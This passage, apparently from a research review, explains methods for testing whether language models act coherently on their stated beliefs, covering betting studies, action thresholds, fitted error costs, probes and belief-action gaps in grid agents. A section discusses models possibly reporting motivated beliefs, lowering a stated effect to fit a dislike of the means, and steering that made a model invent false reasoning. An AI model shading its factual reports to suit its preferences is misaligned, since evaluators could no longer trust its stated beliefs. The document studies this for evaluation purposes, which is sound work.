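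Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reports were consistent with one another, using the law of iterated expectation, which also underlies Potash's comparison of direct answers with calculated ones. They compared the overall probability of illness that a model reported with the weighted average of the probabilities it reported for patients with and without another characteristic. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best.

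Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the test of whether their reported probabilities were consistent with each other. These are separate kinds of coherence, since a model can base its choices on its reported probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent. An error on the consistency test makes a reported belief less trustworthy as a probability, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the belief when choosing.

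To check whether wording affected the reports, the researchers also used a prompt that told the models their probabilities would be scored by squared error. This shouldn't change what a model believes about a patient. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the typical difference between answers to the two prompts was 0.07, no more than its ordinary variation. For Llama-4 Scout it was 0.22, more than twice its ordinary variation. A tester who subtracted one of Llama's reports would therefore reach different verdicts depending on the prompt.

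### Bets against stated beliefs

Choices with explicit payoffs are a harder test. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) examines how models update their beliefs and whether they bet on those beliefs. A later version, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, expands the work on actions.

Updating means revising a probability in light of new evidence. If a model puts the chance of an illness at 0.2, and thinks that a symptom occurs in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, then after learning that a patient has the symptom it should believe

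(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

Pal and colleagues found that after seeing evidence, the probabilities models reported differed from the correct updates of their earlier probabilities by up to 30% on average. So if a tester measures a belief and then adds a detail to the choice prompt, the tester can't calculate the model's new belief from the earlier measurement.

The researchers first tested betting with a fair coin to check that the models understood the task. The prompt gave each model $100 and a market price that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. At a price of 25%, a model that maximises its expected winnings should bet everything on heads. With logarithmic utility, which gives large losses extra weight, it should bet a third of its money. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best bet every time, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

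The researchers then used Metaculus forecasting questions that opened after the models' training data ended. They elicited each model's belief and separately asked it to bet at the market's odds, stressing that it should bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79% of the bets were on the side that the stated belief favoured, and the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than betting nothing would have been.

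The stronger models probably knew how to bet, given their results on the coin task. Their bets were also fairly stable, with a correlation of about 90% between the directions they chose under the two utility functions. But the betting prompt included the market price, which is evidence about the event, and the belief prompt didn't. Suppose a model gives the event a 70% probability without seeing the price, and the market price is 85%. Its stated belief favours betting against the event. But if the model gives the price a lot of weight once it appears in the prompt, it may raise its estimate to nearly 85%, where neither bet has much expected profit and a small change in belief can reverse the choice. The researchers could distinguish this from a real failure to act on beliefs by asking for the belief again with the price in the prompt.

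Another of their experiments is closer to a means-ends test. The models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool that, according to the prompt, gave reliably correct answers. Searching is a means to a correct answer, and a model that is 95% confident should expect it to help much less than one that is 20% confident. Pal and colleagues measured only whether models searched less as their confidence rose, without assuming a particular confidence level at which a model ought to search. On their scale, +1 is perfectly consistent and 0 is no relationship. Most scores were positive but well short of +1, and Mistral Small's stated confidence was almost unrelated to its searches.

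The researchers also told the models that their answers were wrong. A consistent model should defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

Good calibration didn't reliably predict consistent action. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. Probabilities that models stated in words were much better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to answer tokens, but less consistent with their actions (0.36 against 0.47). Sampling many answers and counting how often they agreed gave the highest consistency, 0.61. However, the researchers used sampling only in the experiment with challenges, and stated probabilities only for the bets and searches, so these averages don't show which method is better.

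Pal and colleagues find two explanations plausible. The elicitation methods may miss the confidence a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence that it uses across tasks. In either case, a tester shouldn't subtract the reported belief. These results come from older models, and reports from recent ones seem better guides to behaviour. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the model's other answers.

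### From illnesses to the effects of actions

The model's decision doesn't affect whether a patient is ill, but a net programme is meant to change how common malaria is. If the programme works, districts that adopt it will have less malaria, so the action will help predict the outcome even when the model reports its beliefs perfectly. Applying the sufficiency test directly to the outcome would therefore wrongly fail the model.

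The tester can avoid this by defining the unknown state as what would happen under each action.

| What would happen in the district | What the programme contributes to the end |
|---|---|
| Malaria becomes rarer only with the programme | the full value of the end |
| Malaria becomes rarer only without it | minus the full value of the end |
| Malaria becomes rarer either way | nothing |
| Malaria stays common either way | nothing |

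The believed effect is the probability in the first row minus the probability in the second. If the difference in direct value is the same in every case, a model can choose using the believed effect alone, so the believed effect replaces the probability of illness in both tests.

Nobody can observe which row is true of a particular district, so the sufficiency test, like the scoring of causal beliefs, needs a randomised trial. Suppose a model reads the files of 400 patients from a drug trial and reports an effect of 10 percentage points for each. It recommends the drug for 200 patients and advises against it for the other 200. Half of each group happened to receive the drug in the trial.

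| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends the drug | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Model advises against it | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The reported effect is right on average, but the model recommends the drug to the patients who benefit from it, so the report isn't sufficient. This comparison needs a lot of data. Even with 400 patients, the 20-point gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 10 points.

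Direct value causes a further problem when it varies between cases. Severely ill patients might benefit most from a drug and also suffer the worst side effects, so a model might advise against treating them because of the side effects. Yamin and colleagues assume that utilities are the same in every case, so they would attribute this advice to the model's belief about the drug's benefit, and the model would fail even if it had reported that belief honestly. A means-ends test is meant to separate preferences from beliefs, so the tester should hold costs and side effects constant across cases, or compare only cases for which the model reports similar side effects.

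Both tests also need many cases in which the model believes bed nets have different effects, so a single question isn't enough. A tester could describe districts that differ in climate, current net use and the local mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. Not every district will have had a trial, which rules out the sufficiency test. But the monotonicity test uses only the model's reports and choices, so the tester can still check whether the model accepts the programme more often as its own estimate of the effect rises.

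## Changing beliefs or stakes one at a time

The sufficiency and monotonicity tests only measure how a model's reports and choices vary from case to case. A tester can learn more by changing one component of a decision and keeping the rest fixed. If only the stakes change, a coherent model should keep its estimate of the facts and change its choice once the stakes cross its break-even point. If only the estimate changes, the model should weigh the outcomes as before. Two studies from 2026 tried this, and in both, changing one component often changed the other.

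### The probability at which acting pays

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues had models decide whether to act on an event that might or might not happen. A model can act when the event wasn't going to happen (a false positive) or hold back when it was (a false negative). If the model gives the event a probability p, its expected costs are

acting: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

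holding back: p × cost of a false negative

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the *action threshold*, above which the model should act:

threshold = cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

In one case, a student has passed none of the nine courses from the first two semesters, and an academic adviser has to decide whether to intervene. The loss is 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to intervene before a dropout, so the adviser should intervene if the probability of dropout is above 100 ÷ 1,100 = 0.091. If a model estimates that probability at 0.60, the expected loss is 40 with intervention and 600 without it, so the model should choose to intervene. At 0.05, the expected losses are 95 and 50, so it should choose not to.

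The break-even point is the same as in the bed-net example. Support costs 100 and preventing a dropout is worth 1,100, for a net gain of 1,000. Support is therefore worthwhile when the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 0.091. That probability can stand in for the believed effect of support because the prompt stipulates that support prevents the dropout. A model that thought support would save only half of the students who would otherwise drop out could coherently withhold it at any dropout probability below 0.18. A means-ends test can't stipulate that the action works, because it has to measure the model's belief about that.

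The researchers took 10 cases from each of 20 datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and heart disease. They combined each case with five pairs of costs, which gave thresholds from 0.091 to 0.909, and with eight descriptions of the decision. The table shows four of these descriptions for the lowest threshold.

| Type of decision | What the prompt offers |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 1,100 if the event would have happened |
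| Bet | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the event happens |
| Fee | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Ratio | Missing the event is 10 times as costly as acting unnecessarily |

The prompts never state the threshold. A model that minimises expected cost has the same threshold in every row, so its choice should depend only on the probability it assigns to the event.

### How a wrong choice can arise

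The researchers averaged five probabilities that a model gave from the evidence alone and used the result as its *reference belief*. In a fresh context, they gave the model the same evidence with a decision attached and asked for a probability and a choice together. *Belief distortion error* is the average absolute difference between the probability reported with the decision and the reference belief. *Belief-conditional decision error* is the share of choices that contradict the probability reported alongside them.

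Here are some possible answers about the student, with invented numbers:

| Reference belief | Probability reported with the decision | Choice | Belief distortion | Decision error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | intervene | 0.02 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | hold back | 0.02 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | hold back | 0.55 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | intervene | 0.55 | yes |

A tester who looked only at choices couldn't tell whether the model mistakenly held back because it had lost its original belief or because it had kept the belief and failed to use it. The tester would also miss cases where two errors cancel and the model makes the right choice.

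The researchers used the formula given earlier to calculate the *sampling-noise floor*, the average difference that random variation alone would produce. They estimated the spread of the answers by asking the same questions again. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so the excess distortion is

√(error² − floor²)

or zero if the error is below the floor. An error of 0.10 with a floor of 0.06 leaves an excess of 0.08.

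Decision error counts every wrong choice equally. At a reported probability of 0.10, the expected loss from holding back is only 10 more than from intervening, but at 0.60 it is 560 more. A tester should therefore also report how far the probability was from the threshold for each wrong choice, since a wrong choice near the threshold may just be due to an arithmetic mistake.

### Six small models before and after training

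The researchers tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they reported in the same answer. Random choices would have contradicted it half the time. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

The models' beliefs also changed once payoffs appeared. The excess distortion was between 0.16 and 0.24 for direct answers. A shift of 0.2 could easily change what a model should do about a student it rated at 0.25, but not about one it rated at 0.60.

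Reasoning helped the more capable models apply the payoffs. When Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models reasoned step by step, only 5% to 8% of their choices contradicted their reported probability. The smaller models made this error in 15% to 50% of cases, even with worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning didn't reliably stabilise beliefs, since the excess distortion with reasoning or worked examples still ranged from 0.10 to 0.27.

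The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own reference beliefs, paired with the best actions given those beliefs. The training data never included what happened to the student, so the models could learn coherence without learning to forecast better. To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers left some subjects and types of decision out of the training.

For models trained to answer directly, the excess distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decision errors also fell, but the models still made them in 16% to 43% of cases when training had left out a whole class of decisions, such as both bets and traded contracts. On unfamiliar subjects, by contrast, the models applied the payoffs about as well as before, but their beliefs shifted two to three times as much as on familiar subjects. A model that keeps its beliefs steady when deciding about malaria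 may therefore not do so when deciding about taxes.

Training models to write out their reasoning produced the most coherent decisions. After this training, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases involving familiar types of decision. But on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions did when told to reason.

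In another experiment, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, for example that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The models had to identify which costs were missing, if any. Untrained models answering directly were right only 11% to 43% of the time, and training raised this to at least 85%. Many means-ends prompts mention no costs, so an untrained model may choose without noticing that it has assumed them, and the tester won't know what it assumed.

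Some of the change in beliefs may have been reasonable, because a bookmaker's odds or an insurer's premium can be evidence about the event, like the market price in Pal and colleagues' betting experiment. But the cost of an intervention is little evidence of whether a student will drop out. The published averages combine all eight descriptions, so they don't show how much of the change came from descriptions whose payoffs were evidence about the event.

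The averages also omit the direction of each change. A model that lowers its estimate whenever acting requires giving up more would be adjusting its beliefs to suit its preferences, but the averages can't distinguish it from a model whose estimates shift at random when the prompt gets longer.

### When dislike of a means lowers its reported effect

That kind of adjustment can hide the inconsistency a means-ends test is meant to detect. Suppose a model values rarer malaria at 10 and counts the cost of a net programme as −1. When asked about the nets alone, it estimates their effect at 0.30, so the programme is worth +2. The tester then tells the model that a tobacco company will pay for the programme, that the nets and delivery will be the same, and that the residents won't know about the company. The model now rejects the programme and estimates the effect at 0.05.

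A tester who accepts this report gets 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5 and scores the rejection as coherent. But nothing that affects malaria has changed, so the model's dislike of the company belongs in the direct value of the action. If the tester measures the dislike and finds that it is worth −1, the total is 0.30 × 10 − 2 = +1, and the rejection is incoherent. If the dislike is worth −4, the total is −2 and the rejection is coherent, but because of the money rather than any doubt about nets. Using both the lower effect and the dislike would count the same objection twice.

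People often bring their factual beliefs about an act's effects into line with their moral view of it. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, argue that this is how people resolve conflicts between principles and consequences. In a University of California newsroom article, Murdock quotes Ditto's example that people who think the death penalty is wrong also think it doesn't deter crime. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, describe a general tendency to conflate moral and practical good.

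Payoffs can have a similar effect on people. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment in which unequal payoffs changed the beliefs participants reported about an urn, and affected some types of participant more than others. For one group, the experimenter determined each participant's type using only beliefs reported before they faced unequal payoffs. Someone testing a language model also needs to record its beliefs before introducing unequal payoffs, because beliefs the payoffs have already changed are a poor standard for judging a choice between them.

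Some evidence suggests how this could happen in language models. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a direction in the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B that separated value statements the model supported from those it opposed. This direction almost exactly matched one that separated true from false statements about the alphabet. When the researchers pushed the activations along this direction, the model changed its answers to factual questions and invented reasons to fit. For example, to defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that i comes before h.

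If a model represents "good" and "true" in such similar ways, a bad impression of an action could lower its estimate of whether the action works. But Lu and colleagues produced the false reasoning by artificially altering the model's activations. The direction may also represent agreement in general, since the model had to support or oppose statements in one task and accept or reject them in the other. The experiment therefore makes it plausible that language models give motivated reports, but it doesn't show that dislike of a means produces them in ordinary use.

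### How far it helps to ask about beliefs first

A tester who asks for the belief before mentioning any payoffs gets a baseline that the payoffs can't have influenced. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues compared beliefs from a plain question about a patient with beliefs from a prompt that also stated how bad different errors would be. The table shows how much two answers to the plain question typically differed, and how much answers typically differed between the two prompts.

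| | Plain question repeated | Plain question against question with costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Showing the costs barely changed the beliefs reported by GPT-5 with high reasoning, but it changed Llama's by twice their ordinary variation. For every model except Llama, the beliefs reported when costs were shown also captured less of the information behind the model's choices. Asking for beliefs without showing the costs is therefore a better default.

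A model's dislike of the means itself can still influence its probability estimates. A tester can ask whether a student will drop out without mentioning support, but can't ask what a bed net programme will do without mentioning the programme. If the model objects to free handouts, that objection can influence even the first probability it gives. The tester can partly avoid this by asking how much malaria would fall if the share of households sleeping under nets rose from 30% to 80% for any reason, and then asking separately how much the programme would raise that share.

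The tester can also change a feature of the means that should affect only how much the model likes it, such as whether a tobacco company funds it. Suppose changing the funder lowers the reported effect from 0.30 to 0.10, but an equally long, irrelevant detail leaves it at 0.30. Then the model's attitude to the funder is probably affecting its report.

A model that reasons afresh when it makes a choice may also reach a different estimate from the one it gave in a separate context, even if the payoffs don't affect its estimate. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between its pieces of reasoning.

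The earlier belief may not always be the right one to use, so the tester can score each choice with both that belief and the one reported with the decision. If a rejection is coherent only on the later belief, the tester should report it separately and check whether these shifts in belief consistently favour the choice the model made.

### Estimating how a model weighs errors

Once a tester has a usable belief, the model's choices can reveal how it weighs the outcomes. Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* for the four diagnosis tasks and four model settings described earlier. A model could diagnose the patient, clear the patient or defer. Diagnosing and clearing have the same expected costs as acting and holding back in the dropout example, with p now the probability of illness, and deferring has a fixed cost. With three options,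 the logit formula becomes

chance of an option = e^(−its expected cost) ÷ sum of e^(−expected cost) over all the options

The researchers know the reported probabilities and the choices, and search for the costs that make those choices most likely.

A simplified case without deferral shows how this works. The logarithm of the odds of diagnosing over clearing is then

p × cost of a false negative − (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

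Suppose a model diagnoses half of the patients for whom it reports a probability of 0.20. The log odds of diagnosis are then zero, so 0.20 × the weight on a missed illness equals 0.80 × the weight on a false alarm, and the first weight must be four times the second. If the model also diagnoses 73% of patients at 0.40, the log odds there are 1, which gives weights of 4 for a missed illness and 1 for a false alarm. A noisier model with the same ratio might diagnose only 62% at 0.40, which would give weights of 2 and 0.5. The size of the weights therefore depends on the noise, and only their ratio shows how much more the model counts a missed illness than a false alarm.

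Any systematic error in the reported beliefs distorts this ratio. If the model acts on twice the probability it reports, its true indifference point is 0.40, and a missed illness counts only 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5 times as much as a false alarm. The researchers found that random error has little effect. Noise that changed the beliefs by about 10% on average moved the typical ratio by at most 2.5%, and averaging five reports moved it by less than 2%. These checks don't cover a model that consistently reports half the probability it acts on.

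The researchers tested how well the fitted costs described each model by counting how often its decision had the lowest expected cost given its belief. They then repeated the count with a probability added to the decision prompt, either the model's own earlier estimate or the true value.

| | Costs the model described | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own estimate supplied | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
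|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Without a supplied probability, the models' choices matched their fitted costs in 61% to 82% of cases. This is moderately coherent, but a model can also reach high agreement by making the same choice every time. If a model always defers, a deferral cost of zero fits its choices perfectly, whatever it believes about the patients. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, and their fitted deferral costs were close to zero. A tester should therefore compare the agreement with the accuracy of always predicting the model's most common choice.

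The weights that models said they gave to missed illnesses and false alarms were a much worse guide to their decisions than the fitted weights. Models usually rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking again with a particular patient's details didn't consistently help. The comparison favours the fitted weights, since the researchers chose those to match the same decisions. The models were also asked what the weights *should* be, and a model might sincerely recommend weights that it doesn't follow. Even so, a tester who asks a model to rate how much it dislikes a side effect shouldn't assume that its choices will reflect the number it gives.

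### Stating the stakes

The researchers also told the models what costs to use, then estimated the costs again from the new decisions. The estimates usually moved towards the stated costs, though often too far or not far enough. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

To test whether the instruction had changed only the costs each model assigned to errors, the researchers predicted how much the model would gain from it. The gain is the percentage reduction in the total cost of the model's decisions, calculated from what was actually wrong with the patients. When the researchers assumed that each model kept its beliefs and adopted the stated costs exactly, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they kept the same beliefs but fitted the costs to the model's new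 decisions. The models' responses therefore mostly looked like a change in how they weighed errors, though many adopted the stated costs imperfectly.

More recent models do better. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on 1,248 descriptions of patients who might need emergency care, with 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting. It asked the models for their beliefs separately, without mentioning costs. Decisions generally agreed with the fitted costs in 80% to 100% of cases. GPT-5.4 followed stated costs closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the stated cost ratio was extreme, such as 100 to 1.

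Wording also matters less to strong models. Smolin and Wilder presented equivalent decisions as a probability threshold, a pair of error costs and a bet. The level of belief at which Gemma 3 4B acted differed clearly between these wordings. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to place a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently, which might reflect caution about gambling. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, so the high error rates of the small Gemma and Qwen models shouldn't be taken as typical of leading models.

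The emergency study also shows why it helps to separate beliefs from stakes. Earlier research had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of clear emergencies. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it, was very good at ranking patients by their need for emergency care. When the prompt said a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies the model referred rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary visits. The service therefore seems to have failed more because of how it weighed errors than because it lacked medical knowledge. However, Yamin and colleagues couldn't reproduce the service, and its decisions were somewhat worse than a different referral threshold alone could explain.

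One weakness of this study is that the belief question asked for the probability that the patient "genuinely" needed to be admitted. Whether someone needs emergency care depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, so the reported probability may already include a judgement about the stakes. A means-ends test should instead ask about a plain outcome, such as whether the patient will suffer lasting harm without treatment that day.

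### Stating the probability

The diagnosis experiments suggest that stating a probability in the prompt may not remove differences in belief from a means-ends test. If the prompt says that the net programme raises the chance that malaria becomes rarer from 0.30 to 0.60, the model's choice may still reflect its own beliefs as well as its preferences.

Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model would gain from knowing the true probability of illness. They replaced its reported beliefs with the true probabilities and kept the costs fitted to its ordinary decisions. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of −0.26, but they should have been positively correlated if the supplied probability had changed only the models' beliefs. When they also used the costs fitted to the decisions made with the probability in the prompt, the correlation was 0.75. The supplied probability had therefore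 changed the preferences implied by the models' choices as well as their information.

In particular, the models became more decisive, as though the penalty for deferring had risen. Suppose a model's choices imply a penalty of 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.1 for deferring. It will then defer whenever its probability of disease is between 0.025 and 0.90. For one patient it reports 0.60, and the true probability is 0.70. Correcting the belief shouldn't change the model's choice, because both values are within that range. But if seeing a stated probability raises its penalty for deferring to 0.5, it will defer only between 0.125 and 0.50, and so will diagnose this patient. A tester would naturally attribute the diagnosis to the corrected probability, even though it came entirely from the higher penalty.

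The implied costs also changed when the prompt contained the model's own estimate, which should have given it no new information. However, the prompt described the probability only as having "been estimated", so the model may have treated the figure as coming from a better source. It may also have deferred originally because it gave little weight to its own rough estimate. The fitted costs have no separate term for this kind of doubt, so its disappearance would look like a change in preferences. The researchers also fitted the new costs to the same decisions whose gains they were predicting, so the correlation was likely to improve somewhat. Even so, these explanations don't support the assumption that a stated probability changes only the belief.

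A tester who wants to use stipulated probabilities can measure their side effects by asking for the same choice with no figures, with the model's own estimates and with the tester's figures. Suppose the model thinks that the chance of rarer malaria is 0.35 with the programme and 0.30 without it. The results might look like this:

| Figures in the prompt | Chance with programme | Chance without | Share of samples accepting |
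|---|---|---|---|
| None | not stated | not stated | 30% |
| Model's own estimates | 0.35 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Tester's figures | 0.60 | 0.30 | 80% |

Acceptance rises by 50 points between no figures and the tester's figures, but 15 of those points appear when the prompt contains any figures, so only the other 35 can reflect the larger effect. The tester should describe both sets of figures in the same way, so that the model has no reason to trust one more than the other. The tester should also measure the model's preferences over the ends and side effects again with the figures present.

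A model that scores perfectly when the prompt states the probabilities may still not use its own beliefs when the prompt omits them. GPT-5 with high reasoning was consistent with its fitted costs in every case when the prompt repeated the model's own estimate, but in only about three-quarters of cases when the model had to supply the estimate itself.

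## Looking for the failure inside the model

A tester who has only a model's reports and choices can check whether the reported beliefs could have led to the choices, but can't confirm that they did. If the model's weights are public, the tester can also look at its internal computations. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token, and the model's answer depends on them. If a model says that bed nets wouldn't work and rejects the programme, its activations when it chooses may contain a different estimate of whether the nets would work.

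### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations, without changing the model. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To train a probe, researchers need many examples for which they already know the right answer.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. A powerful probe might even compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations. Researchers therefore tend to prefer simple probes, and sometimes compare them with a classifier that sees only the information in the prompt.

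*Steering* tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers add a vector to the activations, often the probe's weights multiplied by a constant, so that the probe would detect a different belief. If the model's choice changes in the way the new belief implies, the model was probably using something like that belief. If the choice stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may still be using the same information from other layers. In a related technique called *activation patching*, researchers replace activations with those from a different prompt.

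### Bad moves and mistaken maps

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through small grids towards a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model chose one of four moves at a time. The researchers trained a probe to predict the contents of each cell from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probe was right for about 70% of cells and on average placed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it often missed walls.

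Moves can also be judged against the map decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. That share was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. A mistaken belief could therefore explain more than half of the apparent failures on average.

Some of these matches are probably luck. If the goal is up and to the right in an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The model's behaviour also fit the decoded map less well than the true grid. About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61% to 87% were right on the true grid, depending on the grid's size. The model presumably had better information than the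 probe recovered, so a tester who relied on the decoded map would excuse some real failures and fault some good moves.

The researchers also copied in activations from a run where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was best. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying all the layers always did. A tester can therefore read a rough map from a single layer but can't control the model's choice from that layer.

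### Splitting the loss from a choice

An agent can make a bad move because it is uncertain about the situation or because it chooses a move that doesn't fit its own belief. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each contributes, using the same model in a 9×9 grid. The agent has to collect a key to open a locked door that blocks the way to the goal. Its state consists of its position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states.

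The researchers first estimated the model's belief about its state. They trained separate probes for the position, the key and the door, and multiplied the probes' probabilities to get a probability for each state. They then removed impossible combinations and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Next, they used *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer the model's values from its moves. They calculated a value for each state from the model's activations, and adjusted the calculation until the moves the model tended to make were the ones that led to high-valued states. The chance of each move followed the logit formula.

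The *regret* of a move is the value of the best available move minus the value of the move the agent made. Because the agent may be unsure of its state, the researchers averaged the regret over its decoded belief. The result has two parts:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect state information

The *belief-action gap* is how much worse the agent's move is than the best single move given its belief. The *value of perfect state information* is how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned its state before moving.

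Suppose an agent thinks it is probably just left of the key but might be one row lower. The table gives invented values for where each move would take it.

| | Beside the key (probability 0.6) | One row lower (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Move up | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Best move in each state | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

If the agent moves up, the belief-action gap is 3.4 − 2.8 = 0.6, the value of perfect state information is 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2, and the expected regret is 1.8. If it moves right, the gap is zero but the expected regret is still 1.2, because even a perfectly coherent agent can lose value by not knowing where it is. The belief-action gap is similar to residual inconsistency, but it measures lost value instead of counting mismatches. It can also reveal an incoherent choice that happens to work. If the agent is actually one row lower, moving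 up is the best move, even though the agent's belief favors moving right.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to 3,194 decisions, comparing the move the model made after reasoning with the move it made when forced to choose straight from the prompt. The table also gives results for the 762 decisions in states that the probes hadn't seen in training.

| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after reasoning | Unseen states, before reasoning | Unseen states, after reasoning |
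|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect state information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

Across all decisions, the gap accounts for most of the regret before reasoning and a little under half of it afterwards. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. In unseen states, however, uncertainty accounts for most of the regret before and after reasoning. The apparent main source of failure therefore depends partly on whether the probes were trained on the state.

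### Why the gap might shrink

The gap depends on values that predict the model's moves poorly. In states held out from the fitting, the value model predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. A gap usually appears when the fitted values favour a move the model doesn't make, but the values may be wrong rather than the choice. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so a gap of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both cases.

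A control suggests that the activations contained information about which moves were good. In a separate grid with four rooms, the same kind of value model predicted 96.0% of optimal moves when trained on optimal moves, but only 45.4% of the agent's own moves when trained on those. This fits with the agent failing to use what it represented. It could also mean that the value model learned to find good moves itself, or that the agent's noisier choices were harder to predict.

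The probes also became less accurate after reasoning. They identified the exact position in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, and the share of guesses within one cell fell from 95.5% to 60.8%. The model may have stopped tracking its position once it had chosen a move, or it may have represented the position in a form the probes couldn't decode.

The gap can shrink because the decoded belief becomes less precise, even if the agent's choice does not improve. Suppose the agent in the example moves up both before and after reasoning, but the probe's probability that it is beside the key falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Before reasoning, moving right is worth 4.6 and moving up 2.2, so the gap is 2.4, and the value of perfect state information is 0.3. After reasoning, the gap is 0.6 and the value of information is 1.2. The gap has fallen and the value of information has risen, as in the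 study, although the agent made the same move.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 2,465 decisions where every probe's best guess was right both before and after reasoning. The gap again fell, from 0.514 to 0.288. But the probabilities were more spread out after reasoning here too, so this check doesn't rule out the problem. Scoring both moves against the same decoded belief and the same values would better test whether reasoning improves consistency.

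The study also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the fitted values. The researchers interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning to see which move it favoured, and separately asked it whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The favoured move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether any answer was correct. In 66 of the 161 changes from an optimal move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three other cases, the model moved into a wall that it had correctly reported. Wrong answers to these questions can't explain these errors, although the model might have been wrong about something the researchers didn't ask, such as the route to the key.

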